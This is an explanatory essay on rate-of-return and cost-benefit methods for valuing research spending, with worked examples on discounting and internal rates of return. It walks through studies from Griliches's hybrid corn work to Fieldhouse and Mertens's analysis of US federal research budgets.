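# Rate-of-return and cost-benefit studies of research spending, and whether they can be applied to AI alignment research

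## How a return to research is calculated

Economists use rate-of-return studies to estimate what society gets back for the money it spends on research. They made the first such estimates in the 1950s, for American farm research, and have since made them for medicine, industry and whole economies. Some people now attempt similar calculations for research on AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The benefit in that case is a lower risk of catastrophe. Most of these studies use a few tools that firms and governments apply to any investment.

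Suppose a laboratory asks a finance ministry for £10 million to breed a wheat that resists a fungal disease. The ministry wants to know whether the grant would leave the country better off, and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. British officials answer such questions with HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the finance ministry's manual for judging spending proposals. They must count effects on health, security and the environment as well as on income, for everyone who lives in the United Kingdom.

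### Why firms do too little research

The main reason for the ministry to pay for breeding the wheat is that a seed company that bred and sold it would collect only part of the benefit. Farmers would harvest more, shoppers would buy cheaper bread, and rival breeders would cross the new variety into their own. Economists call such effects spillovers, meaning benefits or harms of research that fall on people who did not pay for it. The private return is the part of the benefit that goes to whoever paid. The social return is all the benefits, whoever receives them, set against the cost.

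The gap between social and private returns can be large. *Economic Returns to Public Agricultural Research*, a 1990s survey by economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), cites 1977 estimates by Mansfield and others in which social returns to manufacturing innovations clustered around 50 percent a year and private returns around 25 percent. A company that looks only at its private return will turn down projects that would be worthwhile for society. This underinvestment is usually worst in basic research, where spillovers tend to be biggest. Governments have the same problem. As USDA points out, an American state has little reason to fund research that mostly helps farmers in the state next door.

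Spillovers can also be harmful. If a new product pollutes and nobody taxes or regulates the pollution, the private return may exceed the social return, and companies will do too much research on such products.

"Society" in these definitions usually means a single country. The British manual leaves out most benefits to foreigners, and American farm studies have generally done the same, so a published social return can omit much of the research's worldwide benefit.

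### Discounting

Wheat breeding is slow. Say the ministry pays the £10 million today and the benefit, £30 million after removing inflation, arrives all at once in year 20. (Real benefits trickle in over many years, but a single payout keeps the arithmetic short.) Most people would rather have a benefit sooner than later, and people in 20 years' time will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Economists therefore shrink later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting, the discount rate. With a rate $r$, a benefit $B$ in year $t$ has a present value of

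$$PV = \frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the £30 million is worth £16.6 million today. At 10 percent it is worth £4.5 million, which is less than the research cost.

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal, and it is partly ethical. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British rate was 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 1 for the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe, and 2 for expected growth in consumption. In November 2026 the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline rate to 3 percent, which makes the wheat worth about a tenth more.

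The new figure follows the advice of the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They expected slower growth, and they subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters gives society a reason to save. Their formula gave 1.875 percent. They rounded this to 2 percent after checking it against bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries, then added 1 point because ordinary projects tend to bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. For projects that bring the largest benefits in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, they recommended 1.5 percent. If the wheat were that kind of project, its £30 million would be worth £22.3 million today.

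### The benefit-cost ratio and the internal rate of return

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. For the wheat it is £16.6 million divided by £10 million, or 1.66, so each pound spent returns £1.66 in today's terms. Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives the net present value, £6.6 million.

The internal rate of return comes from turning the calculation round. The economist leaves the discount rate blank and looks for the rate at which benefits exactly equal costs. For a cost $C$ today and benefits $B_1, B_2, \dots$ in later years, it is the $r$ that solves

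$$C = \frac{B_1}{1+r} + \frac{B_2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots$$

For the wheat, £10 million has to grow by about 5.6 percent a year to reach £30 million in 20 years. In a simpler example from USDA, a dollar of research yields 50 cents every year forever, so the internal rate of return is 50 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the same dollar has a benefit-cost ratio of nearly 17, so the two measures can give very different impressions of the same project.

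They can also rank projects differently. A second laboratory might ask for £10 million to improve an existing crop spray, with a benefit of £12 million in year 2.

| | Wheat | Spray |
|---|---|---|
| Cost today | £10 million | £10 million |
| Benefit | £30 million in year 20 | £12 million in year 2 |
| Present value of benefit at 3 percent | £16.6 million | £11.3 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.66 | 1.13 |
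| Internal rate of return | 5.6 percent | 9.5 percent |

The wheat wins on the ratio and the spray wins on the internal rate. The reason is what happens to the spray's £12 million after year 2. If it then earns an ordinary 3 percent, it grows to £20.4 million by year 20, well short of the wheat's £30 million. The spray is the better choice only if somebody can keep finding new uses for the money that pay much more than that. At the full 9.5 percent it would reach about £62 million, but few ministries have a queue of such projects waiting. (The modified internal rate of return deals with this by assuming that payouts earn an ordinary rate of interest.)

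The ratio has its own flaw, which is that it depends on whether a saving is counted as a benefit or subtracted from the costs. Suppose the new wheat also saves £2 million of fungicide, in present value. The ratio is 1.86 if an official counts this as a benefit and 2.08 if the official subtracts it from the costs, but the net present value is £8.6 million either way. HM Treasury warns its officials about this, and also tells them not to reject a project just because its ratio falls below a threshold, since many real benefits never get a price.

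USDA describes two standards for how high an internal rate of return must be before research is worth funding. One is the safe rate of interest, which would justify a hurdle rate of 5 percent or less. The other is the return on investments elsewhere in the economy, which USDA puts at about 18 to 20 percent. The internal rate for the wheat is above the first standard but far below the second.

### What the spending changed

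All these calculations depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the spending, which nobody can observe. British officials call it "business as usual". It rarely means that nothing happens, because other laboratories carry on working.

If a foreign institute would have bred an equally good wheat five years later without the ministry's £10 million, the ministry's spending only brought the benefit forward by five years. The £30 million is worth £16.6 million today if it arrives in year 20 and £14.3 million if it arrives in year 25, a difference of £2.3 million. The benefit-cost ratio therefore drops from 1.66 to 0.23 (ignoring whatever the foreign institute saves by not doing the work). No plausible change in the discount rate would lower this project's ratio as much. The problem is common in research, where several groups often pursue the same result.

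A ministry that already funds research also needs to distinguish the average return from the marginal return. If a breeding institute spends £50 million and produces £200 million of benefits, its average return is £4 per pound. Another £1 million might bring only £1.5 million, because the institute has presumably funded its best ideas already. The benefit from each additional pound, here £1.50, is the marginal return, and it is the figure that matters to anyone deciding whether to raise the budget. A low marginal return may be a sign that the funding system picks projects badly, as USDA notes, rather than that science has run out of good ideas.

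### Valuing a cheaper crop

The £30 million figure has not yet been explained. Economists usually get such a figure for farm research from the supply curve, which shows how much farmers will offer for sale at each price. A better crop variety lowers the cost of growing a tonne, so farmers will offer the same amount at a lower price, and the curve shifts down.

Take a country that grows 10 million tonnes of wheat a year and sells it at £200 a tonne. A new variety cuts the cost of every tonne by £20. Farmers compete, and the price falls, but not by the full £20. Say it falls by £12, and buyers respond by taking 240,000 tonnes more. The yearly gain then has two parts:

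- On the original 10 million tonnes, society saves £20 a tonne, or £200 million.
- The extra tonnes are worth more to their buyers than they cost to grow. The gain on them runs from £20 for the first extra tonne down to nothing for the last, so it averages £10 and comes to £2.4 million.

Consumers get £12 of every £20 saved, about £121 million, and farmers get the other £81 million. The split depends mostly on how strongly buyers and farmers respond to prices. The total depends far more on the size of the saving and on whether every tonne gets it. If the saving rose steadily from nothing on the cheapest land to £20 on the most expensive, the total would be roughly half as large. To turn the yearly gain into a return, the economist repeats the calculation for each year that farmers grow the variety, discounts the results, and compares them with what the research cost.

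Market prices don't reflect the value of some kinds of research at all. USDA gives the example of studies that help a government decide whether to regulate a pollutant. To value such a study, an analyst has to compare the government's decision with the one it would have made with worse information.

### Valuing a longer life

Medical research needs a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, so a year at half of full health counts as 0.5. If a treatment raises a patient from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years, it adds 3 QALYs. If it costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost per QALY is £20,000. Health services can compare treatments this way without deciding what a year of life is worth in money.

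Comparing medical research with wheat research requires putting a price on health benefits. One such price is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death. In a made-up example, each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This is a price for small changes in risk, not the sum for which a person would agree to die.

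Economists estimate such prices from what people do, for instance how much more they pay for a safer product, or from what they say in surveys. HM Treasury prefers behavioural evidence because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. However, the British government's price for a QALY comes from surveys.

Discounting health is awkward too. Under the February guidance, officials discounted health at 1.5 percent instead of 3.5, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. A QALY in year 20 therefore counted as 0.74 of one today, while £1 in year 20 counted as 50p. Freeman and Groom would instead convert each year's health gains into money, at a price that rises with incomes, and then discount that money at the usual rate. They found that if the price rises by 2 percent a year, the result is almost the same as discounting health at 1.5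 percent.

Some health economists doubt that the comparison with money works. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes argues that people cannot save or trade health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later.

### Looking back and looking ahead

An economist can do these calculations before the ministry spends the money, which HM Treasury calls an appraisal, or long afterwards, which it calls an evaluation. An evaluation can use actual harvests and prices, though the economist still has to guess the counterfactual. In an appraisal nearly everything is a guess, and officials have tended to guess too favourably, with costs coming out higher than planned and benefits lower. The manual's guidance is to correct for this using the department's own past errors.

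With research, the forecaster also has to allow for failure, usually by multiplying the benefit by the chance of getting it. At a 3 percent discount rate, the wheat project needs an expected benefit of about £18 million in year 20 to cover its cost. If success would bring £30 million, the ministry should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent. Officials call this break-even figure a switching value. Judging whether the true chance is above or below 60 percent is often easier than estimating it exactly.

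Past returns are an imperfect guide to the return on a new research budget, because they carry over only if research keeps working as well as it did before.

### The kinds of study

Economists measure the return to past farm research in two main ways. In a case study, they follow one innovation and value the supply shift it caused. They must then decide which research spending led to the innovation, which is hard for basic research because one discovery in genetics may help a dozen crops. In a statistical study, they skip that step and look for a link between research budgets and output across many places or years. They then have to rule out other causes, such as better-educated farmers. The table adds the other main kinds of study, and its last two rows cover research that nobody has done yet.

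| Kind of study | What the economist observes | What the economist has to assume or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Case study of one innovation | How many people adopted it and how much it saved them | Which research led to it, and what would have replaced it |
| Statistical study of research budgets | Research spending and output, by place or year | The delay between the two, and the effect of everything else |
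| Whole-economy calculation | Total research spending and economic growth | How much of the growth came from research |
| Study of medical research | Health gains from new treatments | The value of a QALY, and the share of the gain due to research |
| Value-of-information analysis | Present evidence about a decision, and the cost of getting it wrong | How likely each possible finding is |
| Funder's estimate for a speculative project | The budget, and sometimes the results of similar projects | The chance of success, and the size of the benefit |

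## Case studies of single innovations, beginning with hybrid corn

The best-known case study of a return to research is Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn (maize), which he did in the 1950s as a young economist from the University of Chicago. Economists already suspected that technical change came from deliberate spending and not just from luck, but they had almost no numbers to show it, as Griliches (1998) later recalled in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*. Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, counts his corn paper among the first to calculate a social return to research.

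Before hybrids, farmers saved the best ears of each harvest for seed and let the plants pollinate one another in the field. To make a hybrid, a breeder first pollinates a plant with its own pollen and repeats this for several generations, until the line is uniform and fairly weak. Crossing two such lines restores the vigour, and the best crosses yield more than ordinary open-pollinated corn.

Griliches's doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), traces how hybrid corn reached farmers. The geneticist George Shull proposed the idea in 1908, but the weak parent plants produced so little seed that nobody could sell it cheaply. Donald Jones, at Connecticut's public experiment station, solved that problem in 1918 by crossing two hybrids. In 1925 USDA and the Corn Belt's experiment stations began a joint breeding programme, and seed companies bred their own hybrids, partly from the stations' lines.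 Good hybrids went on sale in the early 1930s. Iowa's farmers planted 6 percent of their corn land with hybrids in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940.

Case studies work best for innovations like hybrid corn, where an economist can see who paid for the research, when the seed reached farmers and how much land they planted with it. The economist therefore does not have to infer from statistics that the research had an effect.

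### How Griliches reached 700 percent

In *Research Costs and Social Returns*, Griliches (1958) first estimated what public bodies and private seed companies had spent on hybrid corn research in each year from 1910 to 1955. He then added interest at 10 percent a year, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. At that rate, a dollar spent in 1910 counts as $73 by 1955. The accumulated cost came to $131 million.

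Griliches estimated the benefits by asking what the country would lose if hybrid seed disappeared. He assumed that hybrids raised yields by 15 percent, so that without them a harvest of 115 bushels would shrink to 100, a fall of 13 percent. He also assumed that farmers could grow more corn without the cost per bushel rising, so that under competition consumers would receive the whole saving. On these assumptions, hybrids were worth $341 million a year by 1955. He then subtracted $93 million for the extra cost of producing hybrid seed, which left $248 million a year.

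He made the same calculation for earlier years, when farmers grew less hybrid corn, and added interest to those benefits too. By 1955 the total was about $6.5 billion. He assumed that the $248 million a year would then continue forever.

That gave him a lump sum from the past and a yearly flow in the future. To combine them, he treated the lump sum of $6.5 billion as an investment paying 10 percent, or $654 million a year. The two flows total $902 million a year, or $6.89 for each dollar of accumulated cost, which he rounded to 700 percent. The table also shows his results with 5 percent interest.

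| Millions of dollars, unless marked | At 5 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated research cost | 63 | 131 |
| Accumulated past benefit | 4,405 | 6,542 |
| Yearly interest on past benefit | 220 | 654 |
| Yearly benefit after 1955 | 248 | 248 |
| Yearly benefit per dollar of cost | $7.43 | $6.89 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | about 150 | about 70 |

The yearly benefit per dollar is simply the benefit-cost ratio multiplied by the interest rate. This is why it hardly moves between the two columns while the ratio halves. (A footnote in a draft by Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020), three agricultural economists, gives the two ratios the other way round, but their own formula produces the order shown here.)

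### Why 700 percent is not a growth rate

Griliches's $7 is a yearly payout on each dollar of a sum that already includes decades of interest. It is not a compound growth rate of 700 percent, which would turn $1 into $8 after one year and more than $1 billion after ten. A yearly payout equals the internal rate of return only if it starts at once and never changes, as in the USDA Economic Research Service example of a dollar that yields 50 cents a year forever. Corn research produced almost nothing for its first 20 years, so the 700 percent is not its internal rate of return.

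The figure is also easy to misread because nearly three quarters of the $902 million is interest on benefits that consumers had already enjoyed. Consumers actually gained $248 million a year, or about $1.90 per dollar of accumulated cost.

Griliches also reported an internal rate of return of 35 to 40 percent, at the suggestion of another economist, Martin Bailey, but he disliked this measure. In a passage that Rao and colleagues quote, he complained that it "values a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933", which is the result of 23 years of growth at 40 percent. He preferred to value the 1910 dollar at what it could have earned in some other reasonable social investment. At a 10 percent return, it would have grown to about $9 by 1933.

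The same complaint applies to the crop spray example in the previous section. Later researchers mostly used the internal rate of return anyway. Rao and colleagues describe a collection of 2,242 evaluations of farm research, of which 91 percent reported an internal rate of return and 28 percent reported a benefit-cost ratio.

### What would farmers have grown instead?

All of these figures depend on the 15 percent yield gain. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) put the advantage of hybrids at 15 to 20 percent and described this as widely accepted. In *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, the economist Jean-Pierre Berlan and the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1986) did not accept that estimate because they thought Griliches had assumed what he needed to show.

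Part of their case concerns the size of the gain. In the only early trials they trusted, from Iowa, hybrids had an advantage of 7 to 11 percent. They also traced a textbook's claim of 25 to 50 percent through its three references to the textbook's own author and one government official, neither of whom cited any evidence. Between 1937 and 1945, as hybrids spread through the Corn Belt, corn yields rose by 2.8 percent a year, while wheat yields rose by 4.4 percent a year without hybrids. Fertiliser, machinery and crop rotation were all changing at the same time.

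The wheat comparison is weak evidence. It covers only a few years, soon after the severe droughts of 1934 and 1936, so it depends heavily on how badly each crop had suffered and how fast it recovered. A trial that grows both kinds of corn in the same place and season avoids that problem, and it also rules out fertiliser or machinery as the whole explanation for the difference.

The Iowa trials are a more serious challenge. If the true gain was 7 percent, the $341 million falls by half but the extra cost of seed stays at $93 million, so the benefit-cost ratio at a 10 percent interest rate drops from about 70 to about 22. With a gain of 11 percent the ratio is about 46, and in both cases the benefits are still many times the cost of the research.

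Berlan and Lewontin's deeper objection was that breeders might have improved corn without hybrids. The obvious alternative was mass selection, sowing seed from the highest-yielding plants year after year. Early breeders had discredited selection by choosing handsome ears for corn shows, and yields had suffered. From 1921 nearly all research money went to hybrids, so breeders never gave selection for yield a fair trial.

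Whether selection could have worked depends on why hybrids are vigorous. Shull and his fellow geneticist Edward East believed that a plant benefits simply from inheriting two different versions of a gene. If so, selection could not have worked, because the plants in a farmer's field would keep losing that advantage as they bred with each other. British geneticists thought that a good version of a gene masks a bad one. In that case, a breeder can gradually collect the good versions in an ordinary variety, and farmers can keep saving its seed. According to Berlan and Lewontin, biologists had known for more than 20 years that the British explanation was right.

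They argued that hybrids replaced ordinary corn because companies could sell farmers new seed every year. Farmers could replant seed saved from ordinary corn without losing yield, but seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less, perhaps 20 percent less. On land producing 40 bushels an acre, that is a loss of 8 bushels an acre. A bushel of seed sowed 7 acres, so a farmer would lose 56 bushels of grain for every bushel of saved hybrid seed planted.

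Griliches, however, found that farmers tried hybrids on a small part of their land first and switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per farm. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where the extra yield often did not cover the price of the seed, they stopped at 30 to 60 percent of their corn land. Farmers who were merely falling for advertising would probably not have been so selective. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, gives more weight to the droughts, which he thinks persuaded many of the later adopters, and to the better varieties that followed.

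But this evidence only compares hybrids with the other seed that farmers could buy or save at the time, not with the seed that 20 years of well-funded selection would have produced. Based on Griliches's numbers, hybrids needed a yield advantage of about 4 percent just to cover their extra seed cost. If selection had raised yields by 11 percent, with seed that farmers could save for free, hybrids would have had almost no net benefit left.

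Nobody knows whether selection would have managed that by the 1940s. Berlan and Lewontin themselves wrote that breeders had made selection work only recently. So the 700 percent is best read as the return on improving corn by hybridisation compared with hardly improving it. That is relevant to a government deciding whether to fund corn breeding, but one choosing between breeding methods would need the return on hybrids compared with selection, which must be lower and could be negative.

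### Seventeen industrial innovations

Edwin Mansfield and four colleagues took the same approach to manufacturing in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (1977). They studied 17 innovations, including a machine tool, a construction material, several chemical processes and a dishwashing liquid. For each, they estimated the innovating firm's extra profits, allowing for sales that the new product took from the firm's older ones. They compared these profits with the firm's costs to calculate the private return. To calculate the social return, they added the gains to everyone else, mainly customers' savings.

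The median private return was 25 percent a year and the median social return was 56 percent, both as internal rates. The individual results varied enormously:

- A new kind of thread returned 27 percent to its maker and 307 percent to society.
- A stain remover returned 4 percent to its maker and 116 percent to society.
- A door control returned 37 percent to its maker but only 27 percent to society, so some of the firm's profit probably came at the expense of rivals.
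- An electronic device lost money on both measures.

In about 30 percent of the cases, the private return was so low that the firm would not have gone ahead if it had known the outcome, even though society gained a good deal. These cases are the study's most direct evidence for the underinvestment described in the previous section. The medians are much less reliable, because the sample had only 17 innovations, which were not chosen at random, and replacing two or three of them could move a median by 10 percentage points or more.

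The costs may also be incomplete. Firms draw on university research that they do not pay for, and leaving it out of the costs makes the social return look higher than it was. Mansfield later studied firms' use of this research in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), a survey of 76 firms.

### Dry holes

Griliches chose hybrid corn because it was one of the great successes of farm research. He compared his calculation to working out the return on a successful oil well. A better figure would also include the cost of the dry holes. Using the same method, he got an internal rate of return of about 20 percent for hybrid sorghum, which was less spectacular but still a success.

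His results do show how many failures one such success could pay for. With a benefit-cost ratio of 70, hybrid corn would cover its own cost and that of 69 equally expensive projects that achieved nothing. A funder with 100 projects of equal cost would therefore lose money if one matched hybrid corn and the rest failed, but make money if two did. The funder cannot learn from a study of hybrid corn which outcome to expect.

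Mansfield's sample has a milder form of the same problem. It includes a product that lost money, but because it is a list of innovations, it could not include projects that firms abandoned in the laboratory. Researchers rarely write case studies of such failures, since they leave no harvests or sales to measure and their sponsors have little reason to publicise them.

People have nevertheless used the corn figure to defend research in general. Berlan and Lewontin mention two University of California academics who cited the 700 percent figure in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1984, when the university was fighting a lawsuit over whom its farm research had served. To support that argument, an economist would have to compare the benefits of a whole research programme with its total cost. Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* points out that studies of this kind count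 unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones.

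## Statistical studies that link research budgets to productivity

Soon after his corn study, Griliches turned from single innovations to whole research budgets, which also include spending on projects that failed. In 1964, according to Alston, Pardey and colleagues in *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, he published the first production function to include research. A production function is an equation that relates output to inputs.

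This approach gives weaker evidence of causation. Something else may have raised both research spending and productivity, or the causation may run backwards, if rich or fast-growing places spend more on research.

### From an elasticity to a rate of return

A typical production function looks like this:

$$Y = A \, L^{a} \, C^{b} \, K^{\phi}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $C$ is buildings and machines, $K$ is the stock of past research and $A$ is everything else. Economists first work out how much of the growth in output comes from labour and physical capital. The rest is growth in total factor productivity. They then estimate how closely this growth follows the research stock.

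The research stock is a running total of research spending in which older research counts for less. American government statisticians write off about 16 percent of the government's research stock each year, so $100 of research counts as $84 a year later and about $42 after five years. Nobody can observe how fast knowledge goes out of date, so the 16 percent is partly guesswork.

The exponent $\phi$ is the elasticity of output with respect to research. If it is 0.11, a stock that is 1 percent larger brings 0.11 percent more output. To turn this into a return, the economist multiplies it by the ratio of output to the stock:

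$$\text{yearly return} = \phi \times \frac{Y}{K}$$

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and has a research stock of $60 billion. Adding 1 percent to the stock costs $0.6 billion and, with an elasticity of 0.11, raises output by $1.1 billion a year. Each extra dollar therefore yields about $1.83 a year, a return of 183 percent. If the stock were $400 billion, the same elasticity would give a return of 27.5 percent.

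So a small elasticity can imply a very large return when the stock is small, which also magnifies any error in the elasticity in the same proportion. In the first example, an error of 0.01 in the elasticity changes the return by 17 percentage points. The 183 percent is also a gross return, before subtracting the 16 cents a year needed to maintain each dollar of the stock. Like Griliches's 700 percent, it is a yearly payout, not a rate at which money compounds.

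### Farm research in 48 states

Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, applied the method to farming in the 48 contiguous US states. They had productivity figures for 1949 to 2002 and figures back to 1890 for public spending on research, including extension (the advice that public agencies give to farmers). From 1949 to 2002, farm output grew to 2.6 times its initial level while total inputs fell slightly.

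A state's farmers also benefit from research done elsewhere, so the equation included two research stocks for each state, its own and a "spill-in" stock from other states and the federal government. In the spill-in stock, the economists gave more weight to states with a similar mix of products. Dairy research in New York therefore counts heavily toward Minnesota's spill-in stock, even though the two states are far apart. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that research spills over only to neighbours.

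The elasticities were about 0.32 for a state's own research and 0.24 for spill-ins. Alston and colleagues used the equation to estimate the effect of a state spending another $1,000 in 1950. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit-cost ratio averaged 21 for the state that paid and 32 for the whole country. Wyoming would have kept about $13 of every $24 of benefit, which illustrates USDA's point that a state has little reason to pay for its neighbours' gains.

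The corresponding internal rates of return average 18.9 percent for the state and 22.7 percent for the country, well below the 50 percent that other economists had reported for American farm research. The gap is partly because Alston and colleagues allowed research up to 50 years to pay off. They thought even their own internal rates were misleading, for the reason Griliches gave. If the roughly $4 billion that the public spent on farm research in 2005 compounded at 50 percent a year, by 2040 it would be worth more than ten times the world's projected output. The modified internal rate of return, which assumes that farmers and shoppers reinvest their gains at 3 percent, averages 8.8 percent for the state and 9.9 percent for the country. A modified rate of 10 percent is nearly equivalent to a benefit-cost ratio of 32, because a dollar that earns 10 percent for 50 years grows to roughly 30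 times as much as one that earns 3 percent.

Alston and colleagues also made a cruder check that needs no regression. They divided the total value of farm productivity growth since 1949 by public research spending from 1929 to 1982. The ratio was 25.6 if public research caused all of that growth and 12.8 if it caused half. This makes it unlikely that the high ratios are just an artifact of the regression equation. But the check cannot determine how much of the growth public research caused, which is also the main uncertainty in the regression. They had no long record of private or foreign research, so if those grew alongside public budgets, the regression may attribute their effects to public spending.

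Reverse causation is also possible, because a state with thriving farms collects more tax and can afford a bigger experiment station. The long delays make this less likely, since a harvest in 1990 cannot have raised a budget in 1966, but a state with good soil and good universities could have both productive farms and large research budgets for a century. The economists compared each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent advantages, and got similar elasticities from year-to-year changes. However, they had no source of variation in budgets that was clearly unrelated to farming.

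### Telling shared knowledge from stolen customers

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used federal and state tax breaks to test whether research by some firms makes other firms more productive. These tax breaks make research cheaper, so firms do more of it whether or not they have just had a promising idea.

Statistical studies need to account for two opposite effects that one firm's research has on other firms. Suppose a battery maker invents a better coating. A maker of heart pacemakers reads the patent and improves its own product, while a rival battery maker loses customers. The rival's loss is mostly the inventor's gain, so it explains part of the private return but adds nothing to the social return. An economist who measured only the average effect on other firms would mix the two effects and might conclude that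 research has no spillovers.

Bloom and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring how close firms are in the technologies they work on and, separately, in the products they sell. The pacemaker firm is close to the inventor in technology but not in products. With enough pairs of firms like this, a regression can estimate each effect while holding the other constant. Knowledge spillovers were by far the larger effect. The social return was 55 percent a year before depreciation, at least twice the private return. Smaller firms generated lower social returns because they tend to work in technical niches where few others can use what they learn.

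*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, later added 15 years of data, up to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s and that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4.

Using tax breaks guards against reverse causation better than anything in the farm study, but imperfectly, since a state may introduce a tax credit because its technology firms are already booming. Because the data cover many firms, no single programme can determine the result, as the space race could in a study of federal budgets. The design probably misses some spillovers, because gains to foreign firms, or to customers who get a better product for the same price, may not appear in American firms' accounts. It also covers research that firms chose to do, so it cannot estimate the return on a government laboratory's research.

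### Medical grants and private patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) studied public funding directly in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has separate institutes for different groups of diseases. Panels of scientists score the applications, and each institute then funds them largely by how they ranked within their own panel. An application's success can therefore depend partly on which other applications its panel scored. As a result, some research areas get a little more money than others of similar promise, and the economists used these chance differences to estimate the effect of the money.

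They found that the extra grants led to more patents by drug and biotechnology firms. Simply counting the grants that produced patents would miss most of this effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, cite another study in which only about 7 percent of grants were acknowledged in a patent within 15 years, while about 33 percent were linked to patents indirectly through citations.

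This design probably handles reverse causation better than the others, because the accidents of scoring have little to do with which fields were about to make rapid progress. These accidents also happen across many fields and years, so no single budget surge matters much. To get from patents to a rate of return, an economist would have to value each patent and also count the medical advances that nobody patented.

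### Seventy years of federal budgets

The most ambitious study covers the whole American economy. Firm-level studies miss any benefits outside their sample, while national productivity should include all the domestic gains that show up in measured output. But the study has only one country to observe, and the government does not set research budgets at random, so the effect of research spending is harder to isolate.

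Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, dealt with this by reading the historical record. Their December 2025 revision uses every research appropriation Congress made from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, which together account for about 90 percent of federal research spending. They identified 257 large changes, meaning inflation-adjusted rises of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent in a year, and read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress made each one.

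They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus package and the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. The changes they kept had other motives, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and the Human Genome Project. They dated each change by when the appropriation took effect, not when the money was spent, because firms can see the spending coming years ahead.

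They then estimated how much productivity in each quarter, up to 15 years after a budget change, differed from what they would otherwise have predicted. The prediction accounted for earlier productivity, existing public and private research, spare capacity in the economy, news about military spending, and share prices in industries that do a lot of research.

Productivity hardly moved at first after increases in civilian research budgets. After an increase big enough to raise the government's research stock by 1 percent at its peak, productivity was 0.08 percent higher after 5 years, 0.16 percent after 10 and 0.19 percent after 15. The effect was not clearly distinguishable from zero until about year 8. Much of this delay comes before the research is done, because spending peaks about six years after Congress votes for it. The number of researchers rose within three to eight years, and valuable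 patents and new science doctorates followed, which is roughly the order one would expect if research caused the productivity gains.

Some of the productivity gain came from infrastructure. After civilian research budgets rose, governments, mostly state and local ones, built more schools, roads and power and water systems, worth up to $1.46 for each extra dollar of research stock. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this building, using other economists' estimates of infrastructure's effect on productivity. This lowered the elasticity for research from 0.15 to 0.11. The government's research stock averaged around 6 percent of national output, so 0.11 converts to a return of about 185 percent, much as in the example above. A more direct method gave 171 percent, and estimates from their reliable specifications ranged from 140 to 210 percent.

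At a 7 percent discount rate, a return of 171 percent means that maintaining an extra dollar of research stock forever produces $24.43 of output and costs $3.29, a benefit-cost ratio of 7.4. This is far below the ratio of 32 for farm research, although the return sounds much higher. Most of this contrast comes from differences in units and discount rates, so the figures are not evidence that either kind of research is better.

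Fieldhouse and Mertens also applied the productivity gain they measured in business to the whole economy, including government and households. If those sectors gained less, the return would be lower.

For defence research they could not find a clear effect. Their elasticities ran from −0.13 to 0.20 with very wide margins of error, so they are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or harm. Secrecy may stop military findings from spreading, and more of the money goes into developing weapons than into basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), using data from many rich countries, found a small gain in productivity from defence research. The economist Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, suspects that some of that gain comes from civilian research, since the two budgets tend to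 rise together.

### How much rests on the moon race?

NASA received more of the extra civilian money than any other agency, and its budget changed most sharply around 1960. If the American economy would have done well in the 1960s anyway, the moon programme could make civilian research as a whole look more productive than it was. Fieldhouse and Mertens tested this by leaving NASA out, and the table shows how the estimated return changed under this and other choices.

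| How they estimated the return to civilian research | Return | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main direct estimate | 171 percent | 107 to 222 |
| Including budget changes made for economic reasons | 158 percent | 104 to 208 |
| Leaving out NASA | 160 percent | 62 to 401 |
| Leaving out NASA, with a separate effect for defence research | 684 percent | at least −200 to 500 |
| Holding the elasticities for civilian and defence research constant | 85 to 140 percent | not reported |

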